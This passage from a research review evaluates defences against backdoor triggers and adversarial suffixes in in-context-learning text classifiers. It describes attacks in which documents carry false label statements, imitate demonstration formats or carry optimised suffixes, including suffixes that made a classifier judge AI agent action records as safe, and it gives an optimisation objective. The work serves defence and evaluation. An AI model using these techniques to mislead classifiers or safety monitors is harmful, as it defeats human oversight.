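Suppose p is 1, a is 1/3, c is 2, the constant of proportionality is 1, and the prompt has four demonstrations of each kind. Then R is 16/81, or about 0.2, and the limit is 83%. Adding six clean demonstrations raises R to 1,024/81, or about 12.6, and lowers the limit to 7%. If c is only 1.1, the same six demonstrations lower the limit from 98% to 97%.

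For most clean examples, c should be close to 1. The trigger rule changes the answer only when the trigger is present, so on an ordinary review both rules give the same label. Ren and colleagues therefore choose half of their clean examples for their similarity to the demonstrations already in the prompt, which may contain the trigger, and the other half for how confidently the model predicts their correct labels.

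The formula is better read as a guide than a guarantee. Its terms give the same product in any order, so it cannot explain the effect of position that Zhou and colleagues found. The proof also wrongly assumes that a high average of R across inputs ensures a low attack probability. If R were 19 for half of the inputs and 0 for the rest, the average of 9.5 would suggest a probability of about 10%, but the attack would succeed about half the time.

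The method usually reduces attack success considerably, but sometimes has serious drawbacks. Attack success here is the share of inputs to which the classifier gives the attacker's label, counting only inputs that contain the trigger and belong to classes other than the target.

| Model and dataset | Clean accuracy, before → after defence | Attack success, before → after defence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, SST-2 | 92.6% → 93.4% | 93.3% → 33.1% |
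| Llama-3-8B, SST-2 | 94.7% → 94.4% | 47.6% → 17.2% |
| OPT-66B, SST-2 | 87.6% → 68.6% | 100% → 76.4% |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B, AG's News | 69.3% → 53.8% | 97.0% → 9.3% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, AG's News | 69.1% → 51.9% | 20.4% → 9.3% |
| GPT-4o, SST-2 | 98.4% → 98.3% | 7.2% → 3.9% |

On AG's News, the defence reduced attack success by 49 points and clean accuracy by 12 points, averaged over four open models. For GPT-NeoX-20B, it reduced attack success by 11 points and clean accuracy by 17, a poor trade unless most documents contain the trigger. The attack rarely worked on GPT-4o even without the defence, so that result provides little evidence about the defence's effectiveness.

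Carefully selecting the clean examples helps less than the theory suggests. On GPT-Neo-1.3B with SST-2, random clean examples lowered attack success from 92% to about 45%, while the full method lowered it to 36%. Random examples therefore provided more than four fifths of the full method's benefit, even though a random review seldom resembles the trigger. The added examples may also have shifted the model's preference between the labels, which would help against an attack that always aims for "negative". The benefit levelled off at about six examples.

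### What the operator has to know

An operator who knows which demonstrations are altered should remove them. With only clean demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B classifies 91.6% of negative SST-2 reviews correctly, compared with at most 43.8% when clean and altered demonstrations are mixed. Adding clean demonstrations makes sense mainly for someone who suspects the prompt but cannot edit it, such as the user of a shared template or of another company's service.

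Such a user may not be able to choose the better position. In the attack that Zhou and colleagues study, the publisher controls the altered demonstrations and users do not see them. A user who can add text only after the altered demonstrations must use the order that recovered nothing in three of the eight classification cases.

The defender also has to know the task and its labels, and have a source of clean examples. Mo and colleagues note that open-ended requests may not reveal the task and that a suitable collection of examples may not exist. Ren and colleagues' method of choosing examples also requires access to the model's internal representations and probabilities. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o do not expose these, so Ren and colleagues reused the examples they had selected with open models.

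To establish that examples are clean, the operator has to inspect their text as well as their labels, because the suffix attack on demonstrations and the planted triggers both leave every label correct. Mo and colleagues count an example as clean if its label is correct, even if it contains triggers. That is reasonable when the backdoor is in the model, but risky when an attacker may have written the examples.

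Work on training data suggests that a few bad examples can defeat a defence that relies on clean ones. *SAGE* (2026) cites tests of five such defences, all of which failed when an attacker had altered less than 1% of the trusted set. Examples work differently in a prompt, so that threshold may not apply, but one bad demonstration among six added ones is a sixth of the added set.

Operators who control the model's weights can also fine-tune it to recognise backdoors in demonstrations that include written reasoning, as *Critical-CoT* (2026) does. The paper's training data includes clean prompts too, because a model trained only on attacks may flag harmless inputs.

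## Demonstrations that include attacked inputs, and attackers who adapt

When an attacker controls only the document being classified, the demonstrations in the prompt are often clean. Clean film reviews show the model what positive and negative reviews look like, but they include no example in which it should ignore text added at the end and label only the review.

An experiment on arithmetic suggests that including an attacked input in a demonstration helps. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to simple word problems. With each prompting method, at most 18% of the problems the models had originally solved were still solved under every kind of irrelevant sentence. Accuracy rose when the worked example in the prompt also contained an irrelevant sentence that its solution ignored. The experiment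 used early models, GPT-3.5 and Codex. Nobody had optimised the irrelevant sentences to cause errors, so a learned suffix may be harder to ignore.

### False labels and imitated demonstrations

The *ICL-Evader* experiments show how little clean demonstrations can help. They tested attacks on two classifiers, one using Llama-3.1-8B with 32 demonstrations and the other using DeepSeek V3.1, a much larger model from August 2025. One attack ends the document with a false statement of its label. Another makes the document look like one more solved example, so the model labels the harmless text that follows it instead. The table shows the percentage-point drop in recall for the class the attacker wants to hide.

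| Task | False statement, Llama | False statement, DeepSeek | Imitated format, Llama | Imitated format, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 95.3 | 19.6 | 95.3 | 87.9 |
| Toxic text | 69.2 | 8.0 | 88.4 | 82.2 |
| Illicit promotion | 78.9 | 60.2 | 95.7 | 74.8 |

Adding the false statement reduced the share of negative reviews that the Llama classifier caught from 95.3% to zero, despite its 32 clean demonstrations. DeepSeek was much more robust on sentiment and toxic text, but its recall on illicit promotion fell from 74.8% to 14.6%.

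Other models can resist plain statements almost completely. Liu and colleagues gave Jev, a commercial classifier, emails that contained a forged copy of its own answer, and the average probability of the correct label moved by no more than 0.004. Jev was still vulnerable to optimised suffixes, so resistance to one kind of added text is weak evidence of resistance to another.

The attack that imitates the format suggests that demonstrations can create a weakness. They establish a pattern of text followed by a label, which an attacker can continue inside the document. The attack worked even when its markers and label names differed from the operator's.

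However, the experiment doesn't establish that the demonstrations cause the weakness, because He and colleagues report no attack on Llama without them. The weakness could also come from their instruction to classify "the last message", which after the attack is the harmless text. DeepSeek was most accurate on ordinary inputs with no demonstrations, and the paper is unclear about whether the attacks on it used any. If they used none, the attack can work without demonstrations.

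### Attacked inputs as demonstrations

The obvious remedy is to show the model some attacked documents with their correct labels. He et al. did this for 10% to 15% of the demonstrations, or three to four of the 32. They took the attacked documents from the training data and tested the model on other documents. The next table includes a third attack, which buries the document among harmless texts. The attack columns again show the drop in recall, in percentage points.

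| Task | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | False statement | Buried text | Imitated format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic text | 90.4% → 88.0% | 62.2 → 4.6 | 83.2 → 26.2 | 88.4 → 88.4 |
| Illicit promotion | 90.9% → 89.7% | 95.5 → 51.7 | 47.9 → 0.6 | 95.7 → 95.7 |
| Sentiment | 94.6% → 92.5% | 95.3 → 5.8 | 95.3 → −2.6 | 95.3 → 95.3 |

On toxic text, a few attacked demonstrations almost eliminated the damage from false statements but lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. On illicit promotion, more than half of the damage remained. The results for false statements without the defence on these two tasks differ from those in the first table, so the defence tests evidently used different versions of the attack.

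The defence gave no protection against inputs that imitate the format of the demonstrations. The model probably processes a demonstration containing such an input as two ordinary demonstrations, the second of which gives a harmless text the wrong label. The demonstration therefore can't help the model identify where the document ends.

Written warnings were a poor substitute for examples. He et al. tried three warnings of different lengths in several positions. None of the versions that lowered accuracy by five points or less reduced the success rate of false statements by more than 8.8 points on any task. On the sentiment task, the warnings had no effect on any of the three attacks.

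### Combined defences

He and colleagues then combined attacked demonstrations with a warning and replaced the readable markers between examples with random strings. The random strings should make the format harder to imitate, but they had no effect when used alone. Attacked demonstrations of all three kinds made up roughly 30% of the total. The table shows the drop in recall that each attack still caused for the five versions they report.

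| Task | Accuracy lost | False statement | Imitated format | Buried text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic text, version 1 | 11.6 | 5.0 | −5.2 | −11.6 |
| Toxic text, version 2 | 4.2 | 8.8 | 88.4 | −11.6 |
| Illicit promotion, version 1 | 11.0 | 13.5 | −4.3 | −4.4 |
| Illicit promotion, version 2 | 7.1 | 65.4 | 63.4 | −4.4 |
| Sentiment | 2.5 | −4.5 | 42.5 | −4.7 |

None of the five versions of the combined defence meets the claim in the paper's abstract that it "effectively mitigates all attacks" while lowering accuracy by less than five points. The two that stop most attacks of all three types lower accuracy by about 11 points, and the versions that lower it less leave the classifier open to attacks that imitate the format.

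He and colleagues also did not test the defence against a kind of attack that was missing from the demonstrations. Their results show that the defence carries over to new documents with a familiar attack, but not whether it works against a new kind of attack. This is a serious gap because an operator rarely knows which suffix an attacker will use.

### Ignoring the added text or reversing its meaning

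The negative figures suggest that the model learned to treat signs of the attack as evidence of toxicity, rather than simply to ignore added text. For buried toxic text, −11.6 means that the defended classifier caught every attacked document, whereas the undefended one caught 88.4% of ordinary toxic texts. Version 2 still classified 86.2% of ordinary texts correctly, so it wasn't calling everything toxic.

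That would make sense if He and colleagues attacked only toxic texts, because all the attacked demonstrations would then have the label "toxic". The formula that treats demonstrations as a training step shows how this can happen. Suppose three numbers describe each text, one each for insults, kind words and an added statement that the text is harmless. A positive score means "toxic". The model starts with weights of 0, 0 and −0.8, so the added statement initially lowers the score.

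Each demonstration changes the weights by half its error multiplied by its three numbers. The prompt always contains two clean demonstrations, an insult (1, 0, 0) with target +1 and a kind text (0, 1, 0) with target −1. These change the first two weights to 0.5 and −0.5 but cannot change the third. The table shows what happens when the operator adds other demonstrations.

| Added demonstrations | Weight of the statement | Score of a toxic text with the statement | Score of a harmless text with the statement |
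|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.8 | −0.3 (wrong) | −1.3 |
| Two toxic texts with the statement | +1.0 | 3.3 | 0.5 (wrong) |
| One toxic and one harmless text, both with the statement | 0.0 | 1.4 | −0.6 |

When the demonstrations include two attacked toxic texts, the model catches the attack but starts to flag harmless texts that truthfully describe themselves as harmless. Showing this self-description with both labels brings its weight to zero, so the model ignores it.

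He and colleagues note that such statements are common in ordinary messages, but they measured the performance loss from the defence only on documents without them. The real loss could be higher than 2.4 points. An operator could reduce this risk by adding the same text to demonstrations of every class, though no experiment has compared the two approaches for suffixes.

Attacked demonstrations can also change the balance of labels. If 30% of the demonstrations are attacked texts labelled "toxic" and the rest are evenly split, 65% of all the demonstrations are labelled "toxic". Some of the protection, and some of the lost accuracy, may therefore come from a general bias towards that label.

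### Attacked examples in a retrieval pool

An operator who retrieves demonstrations for each input can add attacked examples to the collection and leave their selection to the search tool. Yu and colleagues tried this on RTE with eight demonstrations and LLaMA-2-7B. They attacked training examples with typos and swapped words, kept the 16,206 altered versions that the model misclassified, and added these to the collection with their correct labels.

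The prompt could contain only one version of each example. Without this rule, the retriever mostly returned variants of the same text, which lowered accuracy and robustness.

The next table shows attack success as the share of clean accuracy lost, averaged over the three attacks. Accuracy under attack can be calculated from the published figures.

| Retriever | Attack success, before → after | Accuracy under attack, before → after |
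|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 74.1% → 63.0% | 18.5% → 27.5% |
| SBERT | 88.2% → 58.5% | 8.5% → 29.9% |
| Instructor | 82.5% → 71.7% | 12.8% → 20.2% |

All three retrievers improve with the defence. Yu and colleagues report a reduction of about 15 points, but they compare SBERT with the defence to BM25 without it. Compared with SBERT without the defence, the improvement is almost 30 points. Accuracy under attack still stays at or below 30% on a task with two labels.

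The simpler defence of randomly adding or deleting words left attack success at 76% and 71%, so the benefit seems to depend on examples of real attacks and not just on noise. Fine-tuning the model on attacked examples gave about 30.5% accuracy under attack, almost the same as the best retriever, which needed no change to the weights.

Yu and colleagues used the same three attacks to build the collection and to test it, so this defence too remains untested against unfamiliar attacks. A suffix would also affect the search, and could make the retriever return more attacked examples, which would help, or fewer.

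Models that classify rows of a table from labelled example rows offer further support. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) replaced some example rows with attacked ones. On a credit-scoring dataset, this raised accuracy under attack from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%, measured on the class the attacker wants to hide.

Their attacker has full access to the model and its examples, which makes the test harder than the fixed attacks used by He and colleagues. But these models can take up to 10,000 example rows, and the attacker makes limited changes to numbers instead of adding words. A conventional model trained on attacked data reached 81.5% on the same dataset.

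### Attackers who know the demonstrations

Tests against fixed attacks generally make defences look stronger than they are. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences, with success rates above 90% for most, although most had originally reported rates near zero. *AutoDojo* (2026) found the same weakness in a classifier that detects instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads. The classifier blocked every fixed attack, but 28.0% of adaptive ones succeeded. Some other defences, especially those that restrict the system around the model, resisted adaptive attacks.

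Similarly, in experiments by He and colleagues, older attacks based on typos and word swaps, prepared on a separate model, mostly had a negligible effect on the same Llama classifier that the false statements defeated. An operator who had tested only the older attacks would have thought the classifier safe.

The closest comparison for demonstrations comes from work on harmful requests. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that two examples of refusals cut the success rate of suffixes made on other models from 60% to 4% for Vicuna-7B. Against suffixes optimised with the examples in the prompt, the reduction was only from 95% to 75%. The difference is not purely due to adaptation, because the second attacker also had direct access to Vicuna's weights. Still, the results show how much more effective a defence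 can appear when the attacker has never seen it.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run the corresponding test on a language-model classifier. Soor and colleagues left demonstrations out of the search, and Yu and colleagues did not look for a universal suffix.

The missing test has two steps. The attacker first optimises a suffix s with demonstrations in the prompt, looking for the highest value of

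score(s) = average over x and D of [ log P(wrong label | D, x, s) − log P(correct label | D, x, s) ]

where x is a training document and D is a set of demonstrations. Unlike CalLogP, this score includes the competing label. The researcher then tests the suffix on new documents with fresh demonstrations.

An attacker who optimizes a suffix against a single set of demonstrations has to know the operator's set, and the suffix may exploit peculiarities of that prompt. If the suffix then fails with fresh demonstrations, the operator could gain some protection by keeping the demonstrations secret and changing them often. An attacker who averages over many sets is looking for a suffix that works whatever the demonstrations are, and if the search succeeds, secrecy offers little protection.

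### A test of the reported protection

A convincing test could use news classified by topic, with label words and topic-related words banned from the suffix. Each of 1,000 test documents, balanced between the classes, would appear unchanged, with the suffix, and with neutral text of the same token length as the suffix.

Replacing the suffix with neutral text shows how much damage comes from length or from an interrupted format. Liu and colleagues used this control when Jev judged whether records of an AI agent's actions were safe. In each of two sets of records, the suffix made all 30 unseen records look noticeably safer, while neutral text of equal length in the same position did so for at most two.

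Researchers would run each version with no demonstrations and with 4, 8, 16 or 32. They would draw at least 20 balanced sets of each size, in random order, from documents the attacker did not use. The instruction, label words and test documents would stay the same, so that only the demonstrations differ.

An evaluation needs to draw many sets of demonstrations because one set can be unusually good or bad. If accuracy under attack has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points across sets, as in one of the tests by Yu and colleagues, the average over three sets has a standard error of 7/√3, or about 4 points. With 20 sets, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points.

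The number of test documents also matters. Suppose demonstrations change whether the classifier's answer under attack is correct for 15% of documents, with a net gain of 5 percentage points in accuracy. The paired standard error of that gain is √((0.15 − 0.05²)/n), which is 1.2 points for 1,000 documents but 3.4 points for 128, so a test on 128 documents could easily miss the gain.

A test of this defence needs at least three attackers. The first optimises a suffix without demonstrations, the second with the operator's exact set of demonstrations, and the third with many different sets. The second attacker's suffix should be tested with both the operator's set and new ones. All three attackers need the same search budget, large enough that further searching brings little improvement. When Liu and colleagues attacked single documents, most successful searches needed more than 1,000 queries,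 and the success rate was still rising when the searches stopped at 2,000.

The results should include accuracy for each class as well as overall accuracy, since a constant answer can otherwise look like protection. Some commercial models also return slightly different probabilities for identical requests, so each prompt should run several times. These invented accuracies show how the comparison would work:

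| Input | No demonstrations | Four demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Neutral text | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Suffix optimised without demonstrations | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Suffix optimised with many sets of demonstrations | 0.64 | 0.58 |

An attacker can choose the more effective suffix for each prompt, so the fair comparison is between the lowest figures in the two columns, 0.60 and 0.58. By that measure, the demonstrations give no protection. If only the first suffix had been tested, they would have appeared to raise accuracy under attack by 12 points. The neutral text also accounts for 6 points of the drop with four demonstrations. If attacked inputs had been compared only with unchanged inputs, those 6 points would have been attributed to the suffix.

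The same design can test demonstrations that include attacked inputs. In one group of prompts, demonstrations from every class would have suffixes from one search method, and the test documents would have suffixes from another. A further group of prompts would use demonstrations with neutral text instead of attack suffixes, to show whether the model needs to see real attacks or only text that it should ignore. Attackers would then search for new suffixes with these demonstrations in the prompt, and researchers would also add those suffixes to harmless documents to count false alarms.
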